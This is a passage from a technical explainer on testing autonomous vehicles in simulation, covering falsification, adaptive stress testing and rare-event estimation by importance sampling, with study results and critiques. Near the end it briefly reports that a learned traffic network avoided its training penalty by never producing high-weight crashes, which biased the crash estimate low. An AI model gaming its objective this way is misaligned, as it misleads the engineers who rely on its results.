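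The researchers deliberately concentrated on the hardest moments, so the figure of 27 per cent doesn't mean that these systems fail in a quarter of real manoeuvres. They also accept that commercial systems are probably better than open-source ones. But the study does show that a few well-chosen parameters can expose many faults in situations with only three vehicles. These faults depend on exact distances and speeds, so a covering array with five widely spaced values per parameter could easily have missed them.

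### Whether the results add up

Passing every test of merging and crossing shows that a car is safe on a whole journey only if safe behaviour in each situation guarantees safe behaviour in any sequence of them. Li and colleagues state this as a condition of their method and cite a mathematical result by Bozga and Sifakis that it holds under certain assumptions about how the autopilot behaves.

Their own measurements suggest that real autopilots may not meet such assumptions. When Apollo brakes from 20 metres per second, it stops in 50 metres. By the time it has slowed to 15 metres per second, it is already braking hard and needs only another 20.4 metres. But if a test starts at 15 metres per second, Apollo needs 31.7 metres to stop, because it has to build up its braking from zero.

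A similar difference caused the Carla autopilot to collide with another car. In one run it crossed safely ahead of an arriving car. The researchers then started a new run from partway through the first, with all vehicles at the same positions and speeds. This time the autopilot accelerated more gently, and the cars collided. In the 2025 study, Li and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in acceleration in all eight autopilots they tested, and in braking in seven.

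Real cars also take time to build up braking force, so this is partly a fault in the description of the situation, which needs more than position and speed. An engineer could add the current acceleration as another parameter. That would make the tests more realistic, but each situation would have more cases, and the method is appealing because it has few.

The method also relies on repeatable behaviour, so the researchers switched off multithreading in Apollo, changed the order in which Autoware runs its modules and held the random settings of the other two autopilots constant. The tests therefore can't reveal faults that depend on thread timing, like the one that stopped Remote Agent.

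Finally, success in a critical configuration has to carry over to easier ones, an assumption that Sifakis has since rejected for AI driving systems. In the 2025 study, three of the eight autopilots met the assumption and five did not, including all four that use a single neural network or similar learned system from camera to steering. Those four failed an easier case after passing a harder one in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of tests, counting only the situations where such failures occurred. One of them, LMDrive, merged ahead of a car 35 metres away but waited when the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, which should have made no difference.

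Common benchmarks can miss such problems. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compared its tests of the four learned autopilots with the Carla Leaderboard, which scores autopilots on longer drives. The Leaderboard's scores didn't separate avoidable accidents from unavoidable ones, and its drives missed hazards that the critical configurations exposed.

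The group concludes that developers should build autopilots to be consistent enough for this kind of testing, and in 2024 it recommended using AI only for perception. Following this advice would make the small test set much more convincing. For the learned systems the group tested, passing the critical cases is useful evidence about those cases, but engineers can't safely skip the easier ones.

### Choosing tests after an update

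A software update raises the question of which tests to repeat. Ebert and Weyrich's answer is cognitive testing, which selects tests according to what a change could affect. They recommend three steps:

1. Find the module that has changed and its place in the system's network.
2. Combine models of the individual modules into a model of the whole system, which shows which other modules depend on the changed one.
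3. Check how the change could spread through these connections and cause malfunctions, and select the tests that cover them.

Suppose an update changes the delivery robot's brake controller. The team repeats the crossing tests because the planner uses the braking distance to decide when to cross. The team skips the tests for the module that unlocks the parcel compartment, which doesn't use the braking distance.

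In the version that Ebert and Weyrich describe for InfoQ, besides choosing tests, engineers keep a database of situations and the behaviour they expect in each, based on laws, expert knowledge and ethical guidelines. Software then infers which rules the system seems to be following from its behaviour and compares them with the expected rules. Ebert and Weyrich admit that rules extracted from a neural network are usually hard to understand.

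Ebert and Weyrich base their recommendation on industry experience. Neither article reports a measured result, such as how many tests the method saved in a project or how often it skipped a test that would have failed.

A simpler, related idea has better evidence behind it in ordinary software. In *Practical Regression Test Selection with Dynamic File Dependencies*, Gligoric, Eloussi and Marinov (2015) recorded which files each test used and repeated a test only if one of those files had changed. Across 615 versions of 32 open-source projects, this reduced testing time by 32 per cent on average, and by 54 per cent for projects with long-running tests.

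Running only the tests that a change could affect saves work when the system has separate parts. Retraining a neural network that controls the whole car can change its response to any image, so the team cannot skip any driving test. Even in a modular robot, a dependency model includes only the connections that somebody recorded or a tool detected. An update that makes the brake controller use more processor time could delay the camera software on the same computer, although neither module uses the other's output. A team can limit this risk by running the selected tests after each change and the full set before each release.

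## Searching for failures instead of covering everything

Falsification means searching for a run that breaks a stated requirement. It usually works by measuring how close each run came to breaking the requirement and using that to choose the next case. If a car stops 9 metres from a pedestrian in one run and 7 metres away in the next, both runs pass, but the drop from 9 to 7 can guide the search. With covering arrays or random samples, the results of earlier runs don't affect which case the team tests next.

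### From a verdict to a score

Most searches need an oracle that returns a number, called a robustness score, instead of a pass or a fail. By the usual convention, described in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the score is positive if the run meets the requirement, negative if the run violates it, and inconclusive at exactly zero. The further the score is from zero, the wider the margin by which the system passed or failed. For the rule about staying ten feet from a pedestrian, the score could be the smallest distance during the run minus ten feet.

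Engineers often write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Fixed rules turn each statement into a score:

- For "always stay 3 metres away", take the lowest margin at any moment of the run.
- For "eventually reach the far side", take the highest margin at any moment.
- For two requirements joined by "and", take the lower of their scores.

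Falsification then becomes an optimisation problem, as *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes. The program searches for the starting state and inputs that give the lowest score, and any run that scores below zero is a failure.

The score is often hard to minimise because a small change in the test case can switch which of two requirements has the lower score, which changes the slope abruptly. A complicated simulator adds more irregularities. Most falsification programs therefore use methods that don't need to calculate a slope. Someone also has to decide how a margin of 2 metres compares with a margin of half a second before combining them in one score.

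### Four runs of the braking test

In the earlier example, a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead on a wet road and the car takes half a second to react. Here, only the car's speed varies, between 30 and 60 km/h. The search program has no model of the physics and receives only the score.

1. It starts at 50 km/h. The car stops 8.9 metres from the pedestrian, so the score is 5.9.
2. It tries 52 km/h. The car stops 6.7 metres away, for a score of 3.7. The score has dropped by about 1.1 for each extra km/h.
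3. At that rate, the score would reach zero just above 55 km/h. The program tries 55 km/h, and the car stops 3.2 metres away, for a score of 0.2.
4. It tries 56 km/h. The car stops 2 metres away and the score is −1, so the program has found a failure.

With a pass-or-fail oracle, the first three runs would all have passed without indicating where to look next. But random testing would also find this failure quickly. Speeds above about 55 km/h all fail and make up 16 per cent of the range, so randomly chosen speeds would expose a failure after about six runs on average. A search saves many more runs when failures are rare, provided that the score falls steadily as the tests get closer to a failure.

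### Predicting the score of untested cases

With several parameters, a straight line through two runs is a poor guide. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores of all the runs so far. For any untested case, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is small near the cases already tested and large far from them. The program then runs a case that looks dangerous or one whose predicted score is very uncertain, updates the model with the result, and picks again.

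In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tried this on software that plans overtaking manoeuvres on a straight two-lane road. The inputs were the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the distance between them. The simulator returned how far the car moved sideways and whether the planner had found a manoeuvre. Sideways movement of more than 3.5 metres counted as leaving the road.

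As a baseline, the researchers ran a full grid of 11 values for each of the three inputs, or 1,331 cases. The car left the road in 56 of them, and in another 52 the planner found no solution from the start. Bayesian optimisation usually found at least one failure of each kind in fewer than 100 runs, including 15 spread-out runs to start the model. They then added the car's position in its lane, the wind and the road's grip, which enlarged the grid to 19,800 cases. The search still needed about as many runs, so they describe it as about 100 times more efficient than the grid.

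That saving is less impressive than it sounds, because finding one failure of each kind doesn't require running the whole grid. Picking cases from the grid at random would find both kinds after about 37 runs on average with three inputs, and about 28 with six. Six inputs need fewer runs because the car left the road in almost a third of the larger grid. The study shows that Bayesian optimisation can find these failures, but not that it finds them faster than random sampling.

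### Changing a scene a little at a time

Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, did compare their search with random testing. They simulated a car that a neural network steers along a winding track using lidar. The input to each test was the position of three round obstacles, and the aim was to find a layout that made the car crash. Their method, meta-planning, borrows from programs that plan the movements of robot arms:

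1. Simulate the car in one random layout, and store the layout together with the drive.
2. Choose a stored drive. Four times out of five this is the one closest to a crash, and otherwise the choice serves to widen the search.
3. Move one or more of the obstacles slightly.
4. Go back to the moment when the car would first have sensed the change, and simulate only the rest of the drive.
5. Store the new drive and repeat until the car crashes.

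The fourth step saves work the same way the saved states did in the fuel-controller study. Counting layouts therefore understates the saving, so the researchers also counted control steps (cycles of sensing and steering), which measure how much driving they simulated. The table gives averages over 20 searches. The genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the most dangerous layouts found so far.

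| Method | Short track, layouts | Short track, control steps | Long track, layouts | Long track, control steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layouts | 84 | 3,009 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 3,457 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 2,199 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Meta-planning, small random changes only | 112 | 3,354 | 197 | 12,673 |
| Meta-planning, guided by distance to a crash | 57 | 1,766 | 110 | 7,518 |

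On the long track, guided meta-planning needed 54 per cent fewer layouts and 65 per cent less simulated driving than random testing. When crashes are easier to find, as on the short track, a more sophisticated search can be wasted effort. The genetic algorithm and the unguided version of meta-planning both did worse than random testing there.

These savings are a factor of two or three, much smaller than the factor of 100 in the comparison with a grid, but they are more believable because random testing is a fair baseline. They come from one car in one kind of surroundings, and Elimelech and colleagues say that other methods may do better in other scenarios.

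### Steering the pedestrian step by step

The searches described so far fix the whole scene before the run starts. But a real pedestrian can change direction at any moment, and the error in the car's measurements changes too. In adaptive stress testing, the search program controls the pedestrian's movement and the measurement error throughout the run.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which each action leads to a new state and earns a reward. At each time step, the program chooses an action for the surroundings, such as a push in the pedestrian's walking direction. The simulator moves the scene forward and reports whether a failure has occurred and how likely the action was. The program uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to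 find sequences of actions with a high total reward.

The reward at each step depends on what has happened:

- If a failure has occurred, the reward is 0 and the run ends.
- If time has run out without a failure, it is −α − β × d, where d is the final distance between the car and the pedestrian.
- At every other step, it is log P(a), the logarithm of the probability of the action a.

The reward uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one collision takes three actions with a probability of 0.5 each. Its total reward is 3 × ln 0.5 = −2.1. Another takes two actions with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.01, for a total of −4.8. The program learns to favour the first collision, which is about 15 times as likely. The penalty α is very large (100,000 in some of the tests), so even an unlikely collision scores better than a run without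 one. The β term rewards near misses, which guides the program before it has found its first collision.

The main result is the most likely failure the program found, along with the actions that led to it. The method has also found failures in ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The ACAS X simulator was too complicated to control action by action, so the program chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators instead.

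Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. They divided a range of starting positions and speeds for the car and the pedestrian into 32 groups. A single neural network trained on all the groups found a collision in every one. Tree search, an older method, ran separately from the middle of each group and found collisions in 21. The single network reached its best result after about 100 rounds of training, while separate networks, one for each group, were still improving after 500.

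The comparison favours the single network because it could use the best of several starting points in each group. When it started from the middle of each group, it found collisions in only 25 groups, while two versions with separate networks found them in 29 and 30. The study's baselines were all other searches, so it does not measure any saving over random testing.

### Where a small change alters the outcome

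In the braking test, the car passes at 55 km/h and fails at 56. Galen Mullins's search looks for pairs of nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes, like these. In his doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (2018), Mullins argues that scores are hard to design and tend to draw a search into a single region. His method needs only a label for each outcome, such as "mission completed" or "hit an obstacle".

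To decide where to test next, the program looks at the runs nearest to each candidate scenario and calculates

value = (disagreement)^g × (average distance)^v

where g and v set the balance between the two factors. Disagreement is the share of pairs with different outcomes. If three of the five nearest runs passed and two failed, then 6 of the 10 possible pairs differ, so the disagreement is 0.6. If all five passed, it is 0. New runs therefore go where neighbouring outcomes differ and the existing runs are still far apart.

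On an artificial two-parameter problem with known boundaries, the method needed 500 runs, compared with 1,100 for evenly spread points. With three parameters, it needed 12,100 instead of 26,200. Mullins then applied a version for many parameters to a simulated underwater vehicle with 18 parameters, and ran about 850,000 valid cases with each method. The search produced more examples of the rarer outcomes, but its large advantage on small problems had mostly disappeared, as the scenarios in its pairs were only 4 to 8 per cent closer together than those from evenly spread points.

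Developers can still learn something from the pairs that they couldn't learn from a plain list of failures. In one pair, the underwater vehicle could not get past some barriers and went to send its data instead. With a longer time window for sending, it stayed safe but didn't finish the mission. With a shorter window, it left the barriers earlier and saved enough fuel to finish, but later crossed a forbidden area on its way home. A developer could see from this that the window's length affected whether the vehicle broke a safety rule.

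Random behaviour makes boundaries harder to find. When Mullins gave some of the artificial cases the wrong outcome at random, the search's performance dropped steeply as the error rate rose to 10 per cent, though it still beat evenly spread points. A single stray failure among passes looks like a boundary, so the program wastes runs around it. A robot whose behaviour depends on thread timing could cause the same problem.

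### Scenarios written by language models

All these methods start from parameters that a person chose. Language models may be able to help with that part of the work. Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026), in *AutonomyLens*, propose a system in which language models write scenarios, run them and suggest new ones based on the results. Their example is a drone that has to follow a missing person through a forested canyon:

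1. A developer describes the mission in words, including changing wind and unreliable satellite positioning.
2. A language model drafts a structured scenario for the developer to review.
3. A second component, also based on a language model, translates the scenario into commands for a particular simulator and manages the run.
4. The simulator records what the drone did and how the surroundings changed, on one timeline.
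5. If the drone loses the person near dense trees, a language model looks for an explanation in the record and proposes variants, such as stronger gusts or an earlier loss of positioning.

A language model could suggest something missing from the parameter list, such as a child on a scooter. This might give it an advantage over numerical searches such as Bayesian optimisation, which can only choose values for parameters they already have.

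AutonomyLens has hardly been tested, however. Agrawal and colleagues describe it as being at "an early architectural stage", and the canyon mission is an illustration rather than an experiment. They don't report how many failures it found or compare it with random testing or another search. They say automation could cut validation effort by 50 to 80 per cent, but this figure comes from initial interviews with practitioners. They also warn that a language model may invent explanations or misread a scenario, and leave open how the system should choose its next test on a limited budget.

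*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* takes up a narrower task, in which language models search for inputs that break a formal requirement. Its running example is a standard model of a car's automatic transmission. Results on such a task are easier to judge, because the robustness score settles whether a proposed input really causes a failure. (Developers also use language models to search for failures in other language models, which is called automated auditing.)

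### When the search finds nothing

A single failure shows that a system breaks its requirement, at least in the simulator. A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret. Running 3 million random crossings without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit doesn't apply to 3 million runs of a search, because the program chose each case based on earlier results instead of drawing cases as often as they occur on the street.

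A search may also miss failures in scenarios it never tried. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, removed the reward for getting the pedestrian closer to the car. With the five-second crossing divided into 50 time steps, tree search still found collisions, but a neural network trained by reinforcement learning found none. When they divided the crossing into 100 steps, neither method found a collision in 100 rounds.

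A third method, Go-Explore, found collisions. It stores the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and tries random actions from there. An engineer who had run only the other two methods might have taken their failure to find any collisions as a sign that the car was safe.

Some failures can't be predicted even with a good score. The braking software with no table entry for 53.5 km/h passes comfortably at 53 and 54 km/h. The four-run search above jumped from 52 to 55 km/h, so it would have missed the gap.

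One remedy is to guarantee coverage using a limit on how fast the score can change. Below 60 km/h, the physics of braking changes the score by at most 1.3 metres for each km/h. A score of 5.9 metres at 50 km/h therefore rules out failures at every speed up to 54.5 km/h. A program can use such a limit to track which cases its runs have cleared and stop once it has cleared them all.

The gap at 53.5 km/h also breaks this guarantee, because the score there violates the limit. With many parameters, there are also too many combinations to clear every case.

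A less demanding option is to set aside some of the runs for independent random tests. If 300,000 of the 3 million runs are drawn at random from realistic conditions and none fails, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. The other 2.7 million runs can go into the search. The team gets a weaker limit on the failure rate than it would from 3 million random runs, but it has a better chance of finding a rare failure that it can repair.

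### Repeated and unrealistic failures

A program that follows a score can keep finding the same kind of failure. In the overtaking study, Awasthi and colleagues tried one version that used only sideways movement as its score and strongly favoured cases that already looked dangerous. It missed one of the two kinds of failure in 5 of 10 attempts. Sideways movement doesn't measure whether the planner can find a solution, so the score did little to guide the program to the second kind. With six inputs, even a less greedy version once needed 472 runs to find both. Alternating between the two scores gave more consistent results.

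That solution requires knowing both kinds of failure in advance. A diversity reward is more general, because it scores failures higher when they differ from those the program has already found. But "differ" is hard to define. If difference is measured by the distance between parameter values, moving a parked car that plays no part in the crash makes an old failure look new. Most of DoppelTest's accidents were repeats of this kind.

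Searches can also find failures that would never happen. A program with full control of a pedestrian can make any car look dangerous by having the pedestrian jump in front of it. The log P(a) term in adaptive stress testing is meant to prevent this by lowering the reward for unlikely pedestrian behavior.

This approach is only as good as the probabilities it uses. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. In the crosswalk tests, the program used each action's distance from an assumed average action instead of measured probabilities of what pedestrians do. A common movement far from that average, such as turning back halfway, could therefore receive a heavy penalty.

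Giving the program a larger reward for likely actions can also make failures harder to find. A well-developed car crashes only after a series of unlikely events, so the program may learn to avoid the actions that lead to a crash. Rewarding it for getting close to a crash helps offset this, but someone has to know what "close" means for the system being tested.

A likely failure is not necessarily the car's fault. In the easiest crosswalk test, Koren and Kochenderfer placed the pedestrian so that average behaviour led to a collision. An engineer still has to check whether a careful driver could have avoided the crash.

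Koren and colleagues argue that finding the most likely failure is useful beyond debugging, because no other failure is more likely. This holds only if the program has found the most likely failure, and they say it may settle on a local optimum instead. Even then, the result limits the probability of each individual sequence of events, not the total probability of a crash. If the most likely collision has a probability of one in a billion, but a million other sequences are almost as likely, the car could still crash about once in a thousand crossings.

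## Estimating how often rare failures happen

To decide whether a robot is safe enough, a team needs to know the combined probability of all its failures. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* treats estimating that probability as a separate goal from finding a failure or the most likely one. Random sampling can produce the estimate, but it takes an enormous number of runs when failures are rare.

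### The cost of plain sampling

If a robot fails in a fraction p of crossings, N random runs produce about Np failures. As in RAND's calculation for deaths, the precision of the estimated rate depends on that count. For small p, the standard error as a share of the rate is very nearly

1/√(Np)

An estimate with a relative error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 failures, or N = 100/p runs. That is 100 million runs for a failure rate of one in a million and 100 billion for one in a billion. At ten seconds per crossing, the 10,000 simulators from the earlier examples would need 28 hours for the first estimate and more than three years for the second. The failure-free bound requires only 3/p runs, but it can't show whether an update has halved the failure rate.

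Researchers do sometimes run enough random simulations to observe rare failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes about 800 million random simulations of a car at an intersection, which took three weeks and produced about 5,000 failures. A simple formula controlled the car, and real driving software runs much more slowly. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that even millions of runs take a long time on a computing cluster.

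### Sampling dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Let P(x) be the natural probability of case x, and let F(x) be 1 if the robot fails in that case and 0 if it passes. The failure rate is

p = Σ F(x) P(x)

where the sum runs over all cases. Now choose another set of probabilities, q(x), and multiply and divide each term by it:

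p = Σ F(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

This is the average of F(x) × P(x)/q(x) when the cases come from q instead of P. The team can therefore draw n cases from q and calculate

estimate = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with w(x) = P(x)/q(x)

The weight w is small for cases the team has made more common and large for cases it has made rarer. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as q(x) is above zero for every case that can occur and lead to a failure.

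Suppose the robot fails only when heavy rain, a child on the road and a dirty camera lens coincide. Each condition occurs independently in 1 per cent of crossings, so the true failure rate is one in a million. The team simulates each condition in half of its runs:

1. All three conditions now coincide in one run out of eight.
2. Each of these failures gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008.
3. In 700 runs, the team might see 88 failures. The estimate is 88 × 0.000008/700, or 1.01 in a million.

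The relative standard error is about 10 per cent, which would have taken 100 million runs with plain sampling.

If the team had included all three conditions in every run, every run would have failed with a weight of one in a million, and a single run would have given the right answer. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) describe this ideal, in which q contains only failures in their natural proportions, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They note that it is impossible in practice because constructing q this way requires knowing p. The example was easy because the team already knew what made the robot fail.

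### Learning what to sample

The cross-entropy method finds a good q by trial and error. It needs a safety score for each run, such as the robustness score used in falsification.

At 39 km/h, the car from the braking test needs about 20 metres to stop on the wet road. Suppose pedestrians step out 40 metres ahead on average, and the distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The car then hits about 3 pedestrians in 100,000.

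1. The program simulates 1,000 pedestrians from the natural curve and probably sees no collision. It keeps the 100 most dangerous runs, which have an average distance of 31 metres.
2. It centres the curve on 31 metres and simulates 1,000 more. It again keeps the worst 100, but gives each its importance-sampling weight, so that distances common in real traffic count for more. The weighted average is about 23 metres.
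3. It centres the curve on 23 metres. About a quarter of the runs now end in a collision, so it uses all of the collisions instead of the worst 100. Their weighted average is about 19 metres.
4. It draws the final sample from a curve centred on 19 metres. Nearly 60 per cent of these runs are collisions, and the weights turn that share back into the natural rate.

About 450 final runs give a relative error of 10 per cent. With the 3,000 runs used for learning, the total is roughly a thousandth of the 3.2 million that plain sampling needs. The method is named after cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, which the program uses to bring q as close as possible to the ideal.

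Engineers have used adaptive importance sampling for driving software since at least 2006. *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems* (Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen, 2006) based each round's sampling on the results of the round before. O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a much larger problem. They simulated six vehicles on about 2 kilometres of a Californian motorway, one under test and five that imitated drivers in traffic recordings. Roughly 500 numbers described each case, including 404 settings of the neural network that drove the other cars. Each run's score was its shortest time to collision.

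The learned sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The researchers also checked the estimated rates for an autopilot without a camera against a plain sample of 1.3 million runs. The table gives dangerous events per million runs, with standard errors.

| Time to collision below | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Learned sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
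| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Learned sampling clearly beats a plain sample of the same size for the rarest events but has no advantage for the most common ones. However, learning what to sample first took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Plain sampling with the same total of 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at the strictest threshold, half that of the learned method. Learned sampling is worthwhile only if failures are rarer than those at the strictest threshold, learning takes fewer runs, or the team can reuse the learned distribution for later versions of the software. For a second autopilot, which used a camera, learning took only 20 rounds of 1,000 runs.

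The learned estimates are also lower than those from the long plain run at three of the four thresholds, in one case by about 2.5 standard errors. For the camera-based autopilot, they are lower than those from a plain sample of equal size at all four thresholds. This may be due to chance, since the same runs count towards several thresholds and the comparisons are therefore not independent, but a sampler that misses some kinds of dangerous event would produce the same pattern.

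### A chain of less rare events

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. Suppose one crossing in ten brings the robot within 5 metres of a pedestrian, one in ten of those brings it within 3 metres, and so on through six levels, the last of which is contact. The probability of contact is the product of the six steps:

p = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × … × P(L₆ given L₅) = 0.1⁶ = one in a million

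The team can estimate each factor from a modest number of runs. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes the version with fixed levels:

1. Start M runs and count how many reach the next level. That count divided by M estimates the first factor.
2. Save the complete state of the simulator whenever a run reaches the level.
3. Start M new runs from the saved states, with fresh random inputs, and count how many reach the level after that.
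4. Repeat up to the last level and multiply the fractions.

If the runs were independent, 5,400 at each of the six levels (32,400 in total) would give a relative error of 10 per cent. In practice, the error is larger because many runs descend from the same few saved states and resemble one another.

Each copy needs fresh random inputs, because copies of a deterministic run would all end the same way. Subset simulation avoids this problem by making small random changes to whole scenarios and keeping those that still reach the current level. Other versions choose the levels during the campaign, for example by always continuing the most dangerous tenth of the runs.

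All of these versions depend on a score that falls steadily as a failure approaches, so they would miss the gap in the braking software's table.

In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for driving systems, industry practitioners said they already used techniques similar to subset simulation. They named scenarios with many parameters as a key limitation.

### Changing only a few moments of a drive

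Importance sampling is difficult for long runs with many parameters because the weights multiply. Suppose a nearby driver is equally likely to speed up or slow down at each of 500 time steps, and the tester raises the chance of speeding up to 60 per cent. Each speed-up multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and each slow-down multiplies it by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The weights average 1 over all possible runs, but a typical run ends with a weight of about 1/24,000. Almost all of the total weight comes from runs too rare to appear in any feasible sample.

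If the tester changes the probabilities at only 5 of the 500 steps, every weight stays between 0.4 and 3.1. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) bases its method on this observation. The surrounding cars almost always drive as people do in recorded traffic. But when a collision is possible within about a second, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

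The network learns by trial and error, but most driving is uneventful, so the researchers removed every non-critical moment from the training data. On a two-lane motorway, this left 0.2 per cent of the time steps. In a related task, where the only goal was to cause crashes, the same type of network learned nothing useful when trained on all the data.

The baseline was plain simulation of the recorded traffic. Both methods had to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. This looser standard takes about 30/p runs with plain sampling.

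| Test | Plain tests needed | Tests with trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The first row has the best evidence, because Feng and colleagues ran 234 million plain tests to check it. The car crashed 0.16 times per million plain tests and 3,210 times per million tests with the trained traffic. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the overall crash rate and the types of crash.

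On the test tracks, a real car drove among simulated vehicles. The researchers calculated the figures for the plain method rather than driving 25 million laps. They also used a simpler traffic model there, because the full one would have required about 10,000 laps even with the accelerated method. The ratios above 100,000 are therefore weak evidence about realistic traffic. All the ratios compare numbers of tests and exclude the training, which ran on a cluster with 500 processor cores.

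Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) start from the problem that existing importance sampling does not scale to long runs with many possible states. Their paper, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, addresses this by letting the sampling depend on the current state.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Members of the same Michigan group have since estimated a crash rate for a complete urban route. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware Universe in about 3,500 simulated laps of a test site with roundabouts and traffic lights. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate they used. The earlier estimate in *TeraSim* was 4.16 crashes per thousand miles. Both papers report 936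 hours of computing, so the estimates may not be independent.

The laps also exposed a fault nobody had been looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path and then stayed stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

But a system that crashes every 330 miles hardly needs importance sampling, because plain simulation would reach a relative error of 10 per cent in about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as the human drivers in the study, plain simulation would need about 33 million miles. The study therefore shows that the method works on a whole route, but not that it can measure the crash rate of a good driver.

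Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, on a commercial truck planner, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated another vehicle cutting in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 plain runs. Runs with a simple driving formula ended in a crash 40 per cent of the time, which suggests that results on academic planners may be a poor guide to commercial ones.

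Adaptive stress testing, a search method that rewards likely failures, caused a crash in 95 per cent of 300 runs, but the crashes all followed a similar pattern. A generative model trained on the most dangerous error sequences caused nine crashes in 300 runs. These crashes were more varied and far more likely to occur, though the truck could not have avoided four of them.

Despite their paper's title, Warner and colleagues report no natural failure rate. Their plain runs show only that the rate is probably below 0.15 per cent in this scenario. Each of those runs took 47 seconds, so if the true rate were one in a million, a plain estimate with 10 per cent error would take the same machine about 150 years.

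Most of the evidence for newer algorithms still comes from smaller problems. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subsets with adaptive importance sampling and reports accurate estimates in numerical examples, for probabilities down to one in 100,000. Aviation engineers ask for one in a billion, which is 10,000 times smaller.

### A confident underestimate

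Suppose the delivery robot has a second weakness that the team doesn't know about. It causes five failures per million crossings, all in ordinary conditions with no heavy rain, no child and a clean lens. The true failure rate is then six in a million.

Only one in eight of the team's 700 runs uses ordinary conditions, so the chance that at least one run shows the second weakness is about one in 2,200. Almost every team using this method would report a failure rate of one in a million with a 10 per cent error, and the small error would make the result look trustworthy. The rare team that saw the second weakness would give that failure a weight of 7.8 and estimate that the robot fails in more than 1 per cent of crossings, nearly 2,000 times the true rate. The estimates would match the true rate only when averaged over many teams.

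*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, calls this problem under-coverage. Systems with several separate kinds of failure are especially prone to it. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), cross-entropy estimates are less stable for such systems because the method may settle on one kind of failure and rarely sample the others.

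Training can make the problem worse. Feng and colleagues penalised their network for crashes with large weights, because these make the estimate less precise. A network that trains only on the traffic it generates can avoid the penalty by never producing such crashes. When the researchers trained their network this way, the share of runs with a crash rose, which looked like progress, but the final estimate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that used hostile manoeuvres 1 per cent of the time at critical moments and natural driving otherwise.

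### A precise answer to the wrong question

The weights also depend on P, the assumed probability of each case. The robot's team assumed that a dirty lens is independent of the weather. If rain splashes mud on the camera, so that the lens is dirty in 20 per cent of crossings in heavy rain, the known weakness alone causes 20 failures per million, but the team's estimate would still be one per million with a stated error of 10 per cent.

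This mistake is easy to correct once somebody notices it. The team knows how often it sampled each combination, so it can update the weights with the new probabilities and recalculate the estimate without new runs. It can also try several plausible values and report how much the estimate changes.

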